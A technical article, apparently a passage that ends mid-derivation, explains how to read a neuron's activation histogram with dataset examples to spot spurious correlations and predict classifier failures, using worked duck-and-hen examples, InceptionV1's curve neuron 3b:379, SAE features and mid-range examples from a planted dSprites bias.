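# Reading a neuron's dataset distribution to find dataset bias and predict model failures

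## What a neuron's dataset distribution is and how to read it

A neuron's dataset distribution is a histogram of the neuron's activations, or output values, across a whole dataset, shown with examples from the dataset at each level from lowest to highest. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to learn what a neuron responds to. It can also reveal faults in the training data. For example, if nearly all the photographs that most strongly activate a "duck" neuron contain a pond, a reader may suspect that the network uses the water, and can look for ducks on dry land to check.

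### Terms, with ducks and hens

A classifier that sorts photographs into two classes, duck and hen, is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, called its pre-activation, and uses it to produce a single output number, called its activation. Many networks replace negative pre-activations with zero, so an activation of zero can come from a pre-activation of −0.1 or −20. In image networks, a neuron usually applies the same weights to every patch of the picture and produces one number per patch. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. In language models, a neuron produces one number per word or piece of a word.

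The last layer has one output neuron for each class. Its value is a logit, the raw score for that class before the network converts scores to probabilities. If the only classes are duck and hen, with logits d and h, the probability of "duck" is e^d / (e^d + e^h). When both logits are 2, that gives 50%. If h falls to −1 while d stays at 2, the probability of "duck" rises to 95%, although the evidence for a duck has not changed. For this reason, *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making pictures of what neurons respond to, describes logits as the evidence for each class. Sorting photographs by the duck logit is therefore a better way to see what counts as evidence for "duck" than sorting them by probability.

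A core feature is a property that makes the label correct, such as the shape of the bird's bill. A spurious feature, such as the water behind the bird, correlates with the label in the data but doesn't make it correct. A counter-spurious example breaks that correlation, such as a duck on a lawn or a hen beside a pond. Dataset bias is a pattern in what a dataset contains or omits that will not hold where people use the model. For example, a dataset in which almost every duck is swimming is biased if the model's users will photograph ducks in parks.

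### Building the display

1. Choose a neuron and a probe dataset, the data to run through the model. The probe dataset may or may not be the training data, and the same neuron can look quite different on another one. Someone who hunts for bias in the training set would normally start with that set or a sample of it.

2. Run every item through the network and record the neuron's activation. A channel gives a whole grid of numbers per photograph, so this step needs a rule for reducing the grid to one. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, take the mean or the maximum. A mean favours photographs that the pattern fills from edge to edge; a maximum favours those where it occurs once, strongly. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) the researchers recorded one random position in each of a million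 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Always reading the centre would have tilted the record towards whatever photographers put in the middle.

3. Draw the histogram. Split the range between the lowest and highest activation into bins of equal width and count the photographs in each. *Visual DNA* (2023), a method for comparing image collections through their neuron histograms, uses uniform bins too, but counts every position of every image. One freak value can spoil equal-width bins: if a single photograph reaches 50 and all others stay between 0 and 10, ten bins squeeze the rest of the dataset into the bottom two or three.

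4. Pick some examples from each bin and put them next to its bar.

5. Colour each bar by class, so that its stripes give the share of ducks and hens at that level.

Colouring a histogram by class is a fairly old idea. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) has a histogram of one neuron's values with photographs of faces in red and everything else in blue, and the two colours separate clearly. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) compares single neurons' histograms across photographs grouped by sex, race, age and hair. About half of each neuron's activations in that network are at or near zero. A tall spike at zero is common wherever a network sets negative values to zero, which makes mild and strong inhibition look the same. Plotting the pre-activations, the values before this cutoff, shows what inhibits such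 a neuron.

Reading the distribution then means going through the activation levels and noting where the content changes, which can happen sharply. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (2019) generated artificial images that activated a neuron within a chosen range. For one neuron known to detect faces, the range from 170 to 200 gave mostly human faces, while dog faces began to appear between 260 and 300. The label "human face" describes the lower range well but would be a poor guide to the highest activations. Some neurons also don't fit any single description. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Partly because of such mixtures, many researchers now read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a large set of directions, only a few of which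 are active at a time. Each direction is a feature, and people read it from examples just as they read a neuron.

### Which examples to show

A probe dataset usually holds far more items than anyone can look at, so the sampling rule determines which items a reader sees. Suppose the duck-and-hen set has 100,000 photographs and a reader is willing to look at 100 of them. The histogram has ten bins, each with at least ten photographs, and the highest bin holds 50.

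| Rule | Pictures from the highest bin | What the reader sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 top examples | 50 | The extreme, in detail | Everything below the top 0.1% |
| 100 at random | 0.05 on average | Typical photographs | The extremes |
| Ten from each equal-width bin | 10 | How the content changes with the level | How many photographs each bin holds |

A random sample of 100 photographs would contain an average of 100 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.05 from the highest bin. About 95 out of every 100 such samples would contain none, and a reader would need 2,000 photographs to expect one. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) measured the same difficulty in an image classifier called CaffeNet, where the highest activation in a random sample of ImageNet grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the sample size.

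Showing ten pictures per bin solves that problem but hides how many photographs each bin holds. Ten pictures are a fifth of a top bin of 50 but only one in 6,000 of a bin of 60,000, and the two rows look alike on the screen. If all ten pictures in the top row show water and one of the ten in the crowded row does, pooling the rows gives an estimate that 55% of these photographs contain water. Weighting each row by the size of its bin gives (50 + 6,000) / 60,050, or about 10%. The display should therefore include each bin's count next to its pictures. Ten is also a small sample. If 74% of the photographs in a large bin show water, ten drawn from it will all show water about one time in twenty.

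Top examples are still a very common choice, especially in automated work where a language model writes a description of a neuron or SAE feature from examples. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the highest-scoring images as the existing basis for explaining vision features, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) bases its explanations of language-model features on the ten highest-activating sentences. Top examples are easy to collect and make a sensible first look, but they cover little of the neuron's dataset distribution.

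Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a channel's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They switched off each channel of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one at a time (an ablation) and recorded how accuracy and error changed on each image in ImageNet's validation set. The 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for about 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 100 for about 1.5%. Each of the top 15 had roughly nine times the effect of an average image, but there are so few of them that weak activations account for most of the total. One channel responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for describing vision neurons automatically, reports a similar problem. Its descriptions fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only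 loosely related to them.

Wider sampling gives better descriptions, at least by the usual test, in which a second model uses the description to tell activating text from other text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), descriptions from examples across the whole range, or from a fixed number per quantile, scored significantly better than descriptions from top examples alone. But quantiles, unlike equal-width bins, hold equal numbers of items, so the top quarter of the 100,000 photographs is 25,000 photographs, and five random picks from it would include 0.01 of the extreme 50 on average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by combining up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

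Importance sampling picks the most informative inputs more often, then corrects for the oversampling so that it doesn't distort the totals. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* to have human raters judge whether a description fits a neuron across all inputs. It cut the cost about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling. The weighting by bin size above is a simple version of the same correction.

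### The base-rate trap

Each bar can be coloured to show its share of hens and ducks. If 90,000 of the 100,000 photographs are hens and 10,000 are ducks, and a neuron's activation is unrelated to which bird is pictured, every bar will be about 90% hen. The bar for the highest activations will contain 45 hens and five ducks, and a reader who looks only at that bar will conclude that the neuron detects hens.

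The same mistake can also hide a link between a neuron and a class. If the top bar of another neuron holds 25 ducks and 25 hens, the neuron looks unrelated to class. But ducks are 10% of the dataset and 50% of the bar, so a given duck photograph is nine times as likely as a given hen photograph to land there (25 in 10,000 against 25 in 90,000). Dividing a class's share of the bar by its share of the whole probe dataset corrects for the imbalance. Here the ratio for ducks is 5. A ratio of 1 means the bar carries no information about the class, whatever the bar's colour. Another way to correct for the imbalance is to draw a separate histogram for each class and scale both to the same total area.

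Class counts in thin bars vary by chance. If a neuron is unrelated to class, a bar of 50 photographs will hold five ducks on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so eight ducks is within the range of chance, but 25 is far above it. A reader who looks through thousands of neurons will find some odd bars by luck alone, and should look for a larger excess before treating a bar as meaningful.

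Features without labels can mislead in the same way, and the mistake is easier to miss because no colour marks them. If most of the dataset was shot outdoors in daylight, so were most of the top examples of almost any neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three active images, so a person who checks only those images cannot tell the right description from one that is far too broad. Comparing each description's share of the active images with its base rate in the dataset shows the difference. Both shares are 100%, but animals make up the whole dataset, a ratio of 1, while pets make up half of it, a ratio of 2.

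The ratio is not enough, because "dog" also scores 2 (two thirds of the active images, one third of the dataset) even though it leaves out the cat. Intersection over union penalizes descriptions that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad. It is the number of images that are active and fit the description, divided by the number that are active or fit it. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". The same researchers tested 18 such measures by corrupting the labels, for instance deleting half of them at random, and checking whether the score changed. Only five passed, including intersection over union, while scoring a description by the top examples alone failed.

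### The Neuron Activation Sorter and other viewers

Interpretability researchers routinely look at the examples that excite a neuron. *Leveraging dataset examples for the interpretation of back-box deep learning models*, a 2020 master's thesis by Houssam Kherraz at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aims to make this step the centre of a tool for finding faults. The tool, called the Neuron Activation Sorter, uses dataset examples as the main way of interacting with a model and has two modes. The Layer Summary mode draws a histogram for each neuron in a layer, with stacked colours for the classes at each activation value. The Individual Neuron mode opens one of those histograms and shows all the dataset images in it. A user can scan a layer for a bar with a strange mix of colours and then look at the images that make it up.

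Kherraz tried the tool on a basic five-layer network for Quickdraw, a dataset of quick doodles, and on VGG-16, a much larger classifier for ImageNet photographs. Kherraz reports that both trials produced a taxonomy of neurons and insights that are hard to get from feature visualizations or saliency maps. A feature visualization is a synthetic image that an optimiser builds up from noise to excite a neuron. A saliency map is a form of attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input, or each earlier neuron, contributed to an activation. The thesis presents the tool as a way to help form hypotheses about potential failures, but two demonstrations by the tool's own developer don't show how often those hypotheses are correct.

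Preferring real examples has a drawback, which *Feature Visualization* had described three years earlier. Dataset examples cover the whole range of activations and resemble the inputs a model will receive. Optimisation mostly yields one extreme image, but it can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, if a neuron activates on photographs of ducks on ponds, those photographs alone can't show whether the pond contributes to the activation or just appears alongside the duck.

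Other viewers summarise activations over a dataset in different ways. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017), which was deployed at Facebook, shows a table with a layer's neurons as columns and single inputs, classes or user-defined subsets as rows. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) draws each neuron's activation distribution for each class as a shaded bar and places individual images on it as dots. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) compares how much the activations of different classes overlap at each layer, and uses the overlaps to find mislabelled images, among other things.

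### From a pattern to a failure hypothesis

A failure hypothesis is a testable statement that the model will make a specific error on a specific kind of input. For the birds, it could be "On photographs of hens beside a pond, the model will answer 'duck' more often than on photographs of hens in a farmyard." This specifies the input, the error and the comparison, and a few hundred photographs could refute it. "The model relies on backgrounds" specifies none of these, so almost any result would be consistent with it.

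*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which maps common combinations of neurons instead of single ones, makes a specific, testable prediction that adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale can switch the model's answer to "great white shark". Kahng and colleagues describe an invented user, Susan, who trains a model to sort questions by the type of answer they require. She notices that the model puts many questions about numbers in the class for descriptions, and that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She gathers all the "What is" questions into a subset, finds no clear pattern in their activations, and moves on to training other models. Her suspicion that the wording matters is plausible, and she could have tested it directly by comparing the model's error rates on number questions that begin with "What is" and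 those that don't.

Predicting an error from a pattern in a display involves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the pattern is in the data, which can be answered by counting, without the neuron. Suppose counting shows that 9,500 of the 10,000 ducks in the bird set are on water, but only 900 of the 90,000 hens are. The display can suggest what to count, but 50 top examples cannot replace the count. If the probe dataset is not the training data, the count has to come from the training data.

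Whether the neuron responds to the pattern is harder to establish. A neuron might detect only flat bills. If its top 50 photographs were all ducks, and 95% of ducks are on water, 47 or 48 of them would show water. Dividing by the base rate would not help, because water appears in 10.4% of the whole dataset and so would be about nine times overrepresented in the top examples, even though the neuron does not respond to it. Comparing photographs within one class does help. If the 500 ducks on dry land activate the neuron as strongly as the swimming ducks do, water is not the reason it activates. If they activate it less, the reason may be water or something else that comes with it, such as the distance of the camera or the hidden feet. Cutting a duck out of its pond and pasting it onto grass changes the background and keeps the bird. Attribution can estimate which part of the picture matters.

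Even a neuron that does respond to water may have no influence on the model's answer, because later layers may give it almost no weight. The evidence that a neuron's description predicts its effect on the output is weak. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's descriptions of language-model neurons to choose which neurons to intervene on. On most tasks, the effect was about the same as intervening on random neurons. Intervening on a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour on any of the tasks tested.

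That last finding also limits what an ablation can rule out. If switching off the water neuron changes nothing, other neurons may carry the same information, and the model may still call a hen by a pond a duck. The model's answers on counter-spurious photographs are more direct evidence, and they need to be scored separately. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 40% of the 500 ducks on dry land and every other photograph. It makes 300 errors in 100,000, so its overall accuracy is 99.7%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature it handles worst, is 40%.

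## A curve neuron that fires on clocks

InceptionV1 is an image classifier for ImageNet photographs. Its training rewarded only correct class labels, yet some of its neurons respond to curved edges. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls these curve detectors likely the best characterised neurons in the network. Most of that knowledge comes from the Circuits project, an attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1. In 2020 its researchers published a study of ten curve neurons in a layer called mixed3b, and they did much of the manual work on one of them, channel 379 (3b:379). Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those images could easily mistake it for a clock detector.

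### From opposing curves to clean ones

The researchers plotted the neuron's pre-activations over ImageNet because the cutoff at zero would have hidden most of the distribution. The mean is about −200. The neuron fires (has a pre-activation above zero) on 11% of photograph crops, each the size of the patch that feeds one position in the channel's grid. Above zero, the number of crops falls exponentially as the activation increases, so strong activations are very rare.

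They then drew crops at random from different levels:

| Pre-activation | What the crops show |
|---|---|
| Most strongly negative | Curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the orientation that excites the neuron most |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arc at all, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, slightly turned, or with some other defect |
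| Strongest | Clean curves in the best orientation, many of them on clocks |

The images at the negative end of the distribution give some reason to doubt that 3b:379 detects clocks. If it did, an upside-down arc should inhibit it no more than a brick wall does.

### Clock or curve

An activation is one number for the whole crop. A crop from a clock might contain part of the rim, a numeral, some tick marks and the tip of a hand, and you can't tell from the number which of them raised it. Looking at more clocks doesn't help, since they mostly share these parts. Clear curves are uncommon in photographs and most clocks have one, so clocks would be common among the highest activations of either a curve detector or a clock detector. As with the ducks and their ponds, dividing by the base rate can't show which kind of detector the neuron is.

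La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, illustrate the same problem with a neuron that might recognise planes or only planes in the sky. *Feature Visualization* gives four cases from mixed4a, the layer after the one with the curve neurons. Dataset examples suggest that these neurons detect baseballs, animal faces, clouds and buildings, while synthetic images suggest stripes, snouts, fluffiness and sky, respectively.

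The two readings of 3b:379 make different predictions for crops that separate the clock from the curve:

| Crop | If the neuron detects clocks | If it detects curves |
|---|---|---|
| A square clock without a curved edge | High | Low |
| The rim of a plate, in the best orientation | Low | High |
| The opposite side of a round clock's rim | High | Strongly negative |
| An arc drawn on a blank background | Low | High |

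Mistaking this curve detector for a clock detector would also mislead a search for dataset bias. Someone who made that mistake might notice that nearly all the clocks that activate the neuron are round, predict that the network will miss square ones, and start collecting photographs of square clocks. The network may have that weakness, but 3b:379 would be no evidence for it, because a curve detector responds to round clocks for their shape, regardless of how other neurons respond to square ones.

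### Tracing an activation back one layer

The researchers first checked the neuron with attribution, which splits the pre-activation of 3b:379 exactly into one contribution per neuron in the previous layer, mixed3a, plus a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron for small arcs has an activation of 8 and a weight of 30, so it contributes 8 × 30 = 240. A line neuron contributes 5 × 10 = 50, and a neuron for opposing arcs contributes 2 × −40 = −80. With a constant of −100, the pre-activation is 110, and most of the positive contribution comes from the small-arc neuron.

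The real list of contributions is too long to read, so the researchers used an optimiser to draw a picture that excites the listed neurons in proportion to their contributions. They took absolute values so that the picture would also include whatever inhibited 3b:379. For crops from across the distribution, these pictures traced the curves. The researchers concluded that the curves caused the activations and that the clocks only happened to appear with them.

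This is good evidence that neither numerals nor hands excited the neuron in the crops examined, but it doesn't cover other crops. Part of the question also remains open, because a contribution of 240 from a neuron in an earlier layer is informative only if we already know what that neuron detects.

Synthetic images of 3b:379 provide a second kind of causal evidence. The optimiser produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for making varied images, which is evidence against the neuron responding equally strongly to something else. Such images may be less useful to a human reader than this suggests. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* found that they helped people predict a unit's behaviour about as much as dataset examples did.

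The synthetic images also show small lines at right angles to the curve, an effect the researchers call combing. They considered two explanations and had no clear favourite. Many curves in the modern world have such lines, for instance the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, so the neuron may have learned to respond to them. Combing may instead be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector from earlier neurons. If the neuron does respond weakly to perpendicular lines, tick marks may add to its activation on clocks, and "curves, not clocks" would slightly oversimplify what it detects. Drawing the same arc with and without ticks would measure how much they add.

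### Labels made without sight of the activations

A person who knows that a crop scored highly will tend to find a curve in it. To guard against this, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of random images from each bin of 100 activation units, and the labels had these definitions:

- **Curve:** an arc across most of the image's width, in roughly the neuron's best orientation.
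- **Imperfect curve:** a similar arc with at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts it.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the best orientation.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.

When the labels were compared with the activations afterwards, they separated cleanly by activation level. This makes it unlikely that the pattern in the display came from the viewer's expectations. It is weaker evidence on whether the neuron detects clocks, because clocks had no label of their own. A round clock in the right position counts as a curve, so a clock detector's activations would also have partly agreed with the labels. The opposing curves are better evidence on this question because they form a separate group at the lowest activations, which a clock detector would not be expected to produce.

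Many images also activated the neuron even though the labeller had found no curve, or only an imperfect one, in them. Attribution pictures showed subtle curves in many of these. The labeller had struggled with faint curves, partly because hours of looking at similar shapes produced afterimages, and the researchers suggest that the neuron may be better than a person at detecting them. That is plausible, but rechecking the labels only where they disagree with the theory would favour the theory. A fairer correction would also look for faint curves in the images that did not activate the neuron. A second labeller who did not know what the neuron was supposed to detect would also help.

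### Curves and angles drawn to order

ImageNet contains almost every kind of curve, but the curves aren't labeled by radius or orientation, and they appear as parts of objects. The researchers first rotated natural images and recorded how all the curve neurons in the layer responded. Each neuron's activation rose and fell smoothly around one orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. A rotated clock is still a clock, so this pattern is easier to explain if the neurons detect curves rather than clocks.

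They then drew their own curves so they could vary one property at a time. Some simple arcs activated the curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their dataset average. The arcs that produced the strongest activations had about the same orientation and curvature as the synthetic images. None of the arcs included a clock, so a clock isn't necessary for a strong response. The neurons also responded to a wide range of radii, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference.

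That tolerance raised the possibility that the neurons respond to any shape with edges in roughly the right places. They do respond partially to straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius, in a narrow band of orientations. To test this possibility, the researchers drew angles. An angle excited a neuron somewhat when either of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and most when the whole angle came closest to that curve's shape. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the peak activation increased at each stage. So roundness matters as well as edge direction, at least in comparison with angles, though the researchers could not draw every possible shape.

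The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move an activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" therefore accurately describes the average behaviour but is less reliable for any particular curve.

Drawings can also mislead where photographs would not. When tested on drawings, neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, appears to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and a preference for tilted circles explains all of these responses. Synthetic stimuli test only the properties that someone thought to vary, and here the idea of a tilted circle came from the dataset examples.

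In a further check, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) used the weights to work out how the network builds its curve detectors, then wrote an artificial network by hand on the same principles. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations, which shows that a design made for curves is enough to produce the behaviour. Because the comparison used drawn curves, it would not have revealed an additional response to something else in photographs.

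### Which activations matter

A neuron can be very selective when it fires strongly and still respond to other things most of the time. Strong activations of 3b:379 are so rare that they are invisible on an ordinary plot of its distribution. On that plot, the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves. Labelling errors could produce much of this apparent evidence against the curve reading. Among 100,000 crops, about 89,000 would not activate the neuron. If a labeller wrongly saw a curve in 2% of those, the 1,780 mistakes could easily outnumber all the strong activations. The researchers therefore did not report what fraction of all curves the neuron detects.

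They used *contribution to expected value* instead, which is an activation multiplied by its probability density, x · p(x). The sum over all activation levels is the neuron's mean activation. An activation of zero contributes nothing however common it is, and one of 400 contributes as much as four of 100. The measure approximates how much each activation level influences later layers. It may understate the importance of strong activations, because some later steps keep only the highest value in a neighbourhood.

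By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The researchers consider this consistent with a curve detector and explain the rest as labelling errors or noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The attribution pictures partly support this explanation, since they revealed curves in images with other labels. But 45% is a large remainder, and the pictures alone don't show how much of it comes from curves that the labelling missed.

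Because the tail is roughly exponential, we can estimate how much each activation level contributes to the total. If m is the mean activation among crops that fire, the share of those crops above a level t is e^(−t/m), and their share of the total activation is (1 + t/m) · e^(−t/m). Activations near m, an ordinary level of firing, contribute the most. Assuming a perfectly exponential tail, a neuron that fires on 11% of crops would get about half of its total activation from the strongest 2% of all crops.

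Contribution to expected value measures only the neuron's own output. In their ResNet-50 ablations, Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect on the network's answers. They ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the effects on accuracy and error, whether helpful or harmful. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

| Strongest inputs | Share of total activation, ideal exponential neuron | Share of ablation effect, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
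|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 9% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 49% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | Over 99% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 100% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

The ablation effect is spread far more widely, partly because of the unit of measurement. The second column ranks small crops, most of which leave the neuron inactive, while Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole photographs by a channel's mean over all positions. A curve detector that is inactive at 89% of positions will usually fire somewhere in a photograph, so ablating it changes something in almost every image. The spread also depends on the layer. The top tenth of images accounts for barely more than a tenth of the effect in the first layer and about four tenths in the last group.

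La Rosa and colleagues tested this another way, by dividing the nonzero activations of neurons in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, into five bands and masking one band at a time. Masking changed 9.7%, 12.9%, 12.3%, 11.6% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, from the lowest band to the highest. They conclude that the full range of activations affects the network's decisions. However, masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, as many as masking the entire second-lowest band. Strong activations seem to matter a good deal individually, even though weaker ones have a large effect together.

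An activation can influence a network's answer without having a simple meaning. In 93% of the neurons the researchers sampled, the lowest band received only a vague description, such as "black or blue or grey". Their method gives similar descriptions to untrained networks, so these descriptions probably mean that it found nothing specific. Higher bands tended to have more specific descriptions. When the researchers inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, but warn that this judgement is subjective. The middle of the range is a better place to look for dataset bias than the very bottom, because it affects predictions about as much as the top and its images usually have something identifiable in common.

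### Sampling the whole range of SAE features

Gorton used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study features in five early layers of InceptionV1. To avoid being misled by top examples, Gorton divided the range from zero to each feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images at random from each interval. The features Gorton presents looked fairly interpretable at every activation level. Starting at zero suits SAE features because they have no negative activations, but it leaves the display without a counterpart to the opposing curves at the bottom of 3b:379's distribution.

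Gorton also repeated the test with drawn curves. Some features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no single neuron had covered. One explanation for these gaps is the layer's "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations. Gorton found that one of them, 3b:359, split mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose, as expected if the autoencoder was at fault.

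Another neuron in the layer responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and one for boundaries with fur. As with the clocks, a reader would have had trouble telling from the neuron's top examples whether the fur mattered or simply came with the animals.

Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic test. InceptionV1 divides mixed3a and mixed3b into parallel branches, and the autoencoders for these layers each covered only one branch. Gorton later added experiments to the paper showing that many features are probably spread across branches. Gorton says that the features already found remain valid, but that autoencoders covering one branch will miss others.

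In the same year as Gorton, Oikarinen and Weng used eight equal intervals to chart which classes activate a neuron at each level. One neuron responds to birds at every level, but the kind of bird changes from level to level, which the top examples alone would not have shown. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) instead interprets SAE features from their top-activating images, on the reasoning that a concept that appears there often must be strongly associated with the feature. For one feature, the top classes include Western, California, herring and slaty-backed gulls. The paper also usefully reports how often the feature is active in each of its top ten classes. But gulls tend to appear in photographs with sea or sky, so the feature may depend on the bird or on its surroundings.

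## Blond hair and gender: examples near a classifier's decision boundary

A neuron's top examples rarely include gulls in a car park or the sea without gulls, because gulls and sea together tend to produce the highest activations. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) argue that the middle of an output neuron's dataset distribution is a better place to look for such exceptions. In the paper, which appeared at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025, they test the idea on a bias they planted and on two standard sets of photographs. On the photographs, they also retrained the classifier on mid-range examples, which are inputs with a logit near zero.

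### A planted link between shape and position

The researchers planted the bias in dSprites, a set of about 700,000 small images that each show a white square, oval or heart on a black background. Shape, size, rotation and position vary independently, so position normally carries no information about shape. For a bias level b, the researchers replaced a share b of the training images with ones in which squares were always on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They drew the rest at random, and a third of those fit the pattern by chance, so the pattern holds in b + (1 − b)/3 of the training set. At b = 0.4, that is 60%.

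They trained a small network to name the shape, ranked images by the logit for "square", and displayed six from each of two places in the ranking:

| Place in the ranking | What the six images show |
|---|---|
| Highest logits | Six large squares, whose positions do not reflect the bias |
| Around zero | Three other shapes on the left, one square on the left, two squares elsewhere |

Someone who saw only the top six might conclude that the network prefers large squares, and would have no reason to suspect that position matters. The three ovals or hearts on the left are a clue that it does, because they are where a square usually appears but are not squares.

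Six images is a very small sample, though. If position had no effect on the logit and the images were spread evenly, all three non-squares would be on the left one time in 27, or about 4%. A reader who hadn't predicted a position would have found three in the middle or three on the right just as striking, which raises the figure to 11%. The squares add no evidence, since chance alone would put about two out of three away from the left. Counting the positions of a few hundred non-squares with logits near zero would give a much firmer answer.

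The network's internal representations give better evidence that it had learned the link. The researchers compared these representations for every pair among 1,000 test images. When they sorted the images by position, narrow bands of similar representations appeared, which were absent in a network trained without the bias. At b = 0.9, the bands became a clear pattern, and accuracy on an unbiased test set fell to nearly chance. The researchers report the same contrast between top and mid-range examples at b = 0.9.

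At b = 0.4, however, the network did better on the unbiased test set than one trained without bias. The researchers conjecture that the extra signal made the task easier to learn. So the mid-range examples reflected a real association, but a prediction of lower overall accuracy based on it would have been wrong. The network might still call ovals on the left "square" more often than ovals elsewhere, but overall accuracy wouldn't show this.

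### Why counter-spurious examples score near zero

Suppose the logit for "square" is 3 × core + 2 × spurious − 2.5, where core is 1 if the shape is a square and spurious is 1 if it is on the left. Both are 0 otherwise. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity a positive logit means the network answers "square". The last column swaps the two weights.

| Image | 3 × core + 2 × spurious − 2.5 | 2 × core + 3 × spurious − 2.5 |
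|---|---|---|
| Square on the left | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Square elsewhere | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Other shape on the left | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other shape elsewhere | −2.5 | −2.5 |

With the first weights, the network classifies all four kinds of image correctly. Images with both features get the highest logits, and images with only one get logits near zero. Squares outside the usual position score just above zero, and other shapes in that position score just below.

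Swapping the weights doesn't change the top or bottom of the ranking, but the network now gets both kinds of counter-spurious example wrong. Two networks can therefore have identical top examples even though one of them fails whenever shape and position conflict.

The argument holds only if the two features have similar influence. If the weights for being a square and being on the left are a and b, and the constant is −(a + b)/2, a square elsewhere scores (a − b)/2 and another shape on the left scores (b − a)/2. With weights of 4.5 and 0.5, these scores are 2 and −2, so counter-spurious examples are close to the extremes and the bias does little harm. With weights of 0.5 and 4.5, the scores are −2 and 2, so the network is confidently wrong on these examples. A very strong bias would therefore be easier to find among the confident errors than in the middle of the range.

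Counter-spurious examples are not the only ones with logits near zero. An ambiguous image that has each feature at half strength has a logit of 1.5 + 1 − 2.5 = 0. A mislabelled training image can also have a logit near zero, because its features push the logit toward one class while training on its label pushes it toward the other.

The formula doesn't fit the planted experiment perfectly. It ranks squares on the left above all other squares, but the six highest logits belonged to large squares in various positions. Perhaps size matters more than position among the highest logits, or position matters less once the shape is clear.

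A logit of zero is also only roughly the decision boundary. A classifier normally picks the class with the highest logit, so with two classes the boundary is where the two logits are equal. That coincides with zero only if one logit is the negative of the other.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar switch from an idealised dataset. Each example has a core feature of +1 or −1, which matches its class, and a spurious feature of +B or −B, which agrees with the class with probability ρ. The centre of the +1 class, which is the average of its examples, has a core value of 1 and a spurious value of (2ρ − 1)B, and both signs are reversed for the −1 class. If a classifier assigns each example to the class with the nearer centre, the example's score for its own class is proportional to 1 + (2ρ − 1)B² when its two features agree in sign and 1 − (2ρ − 1)B² when they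 don't.

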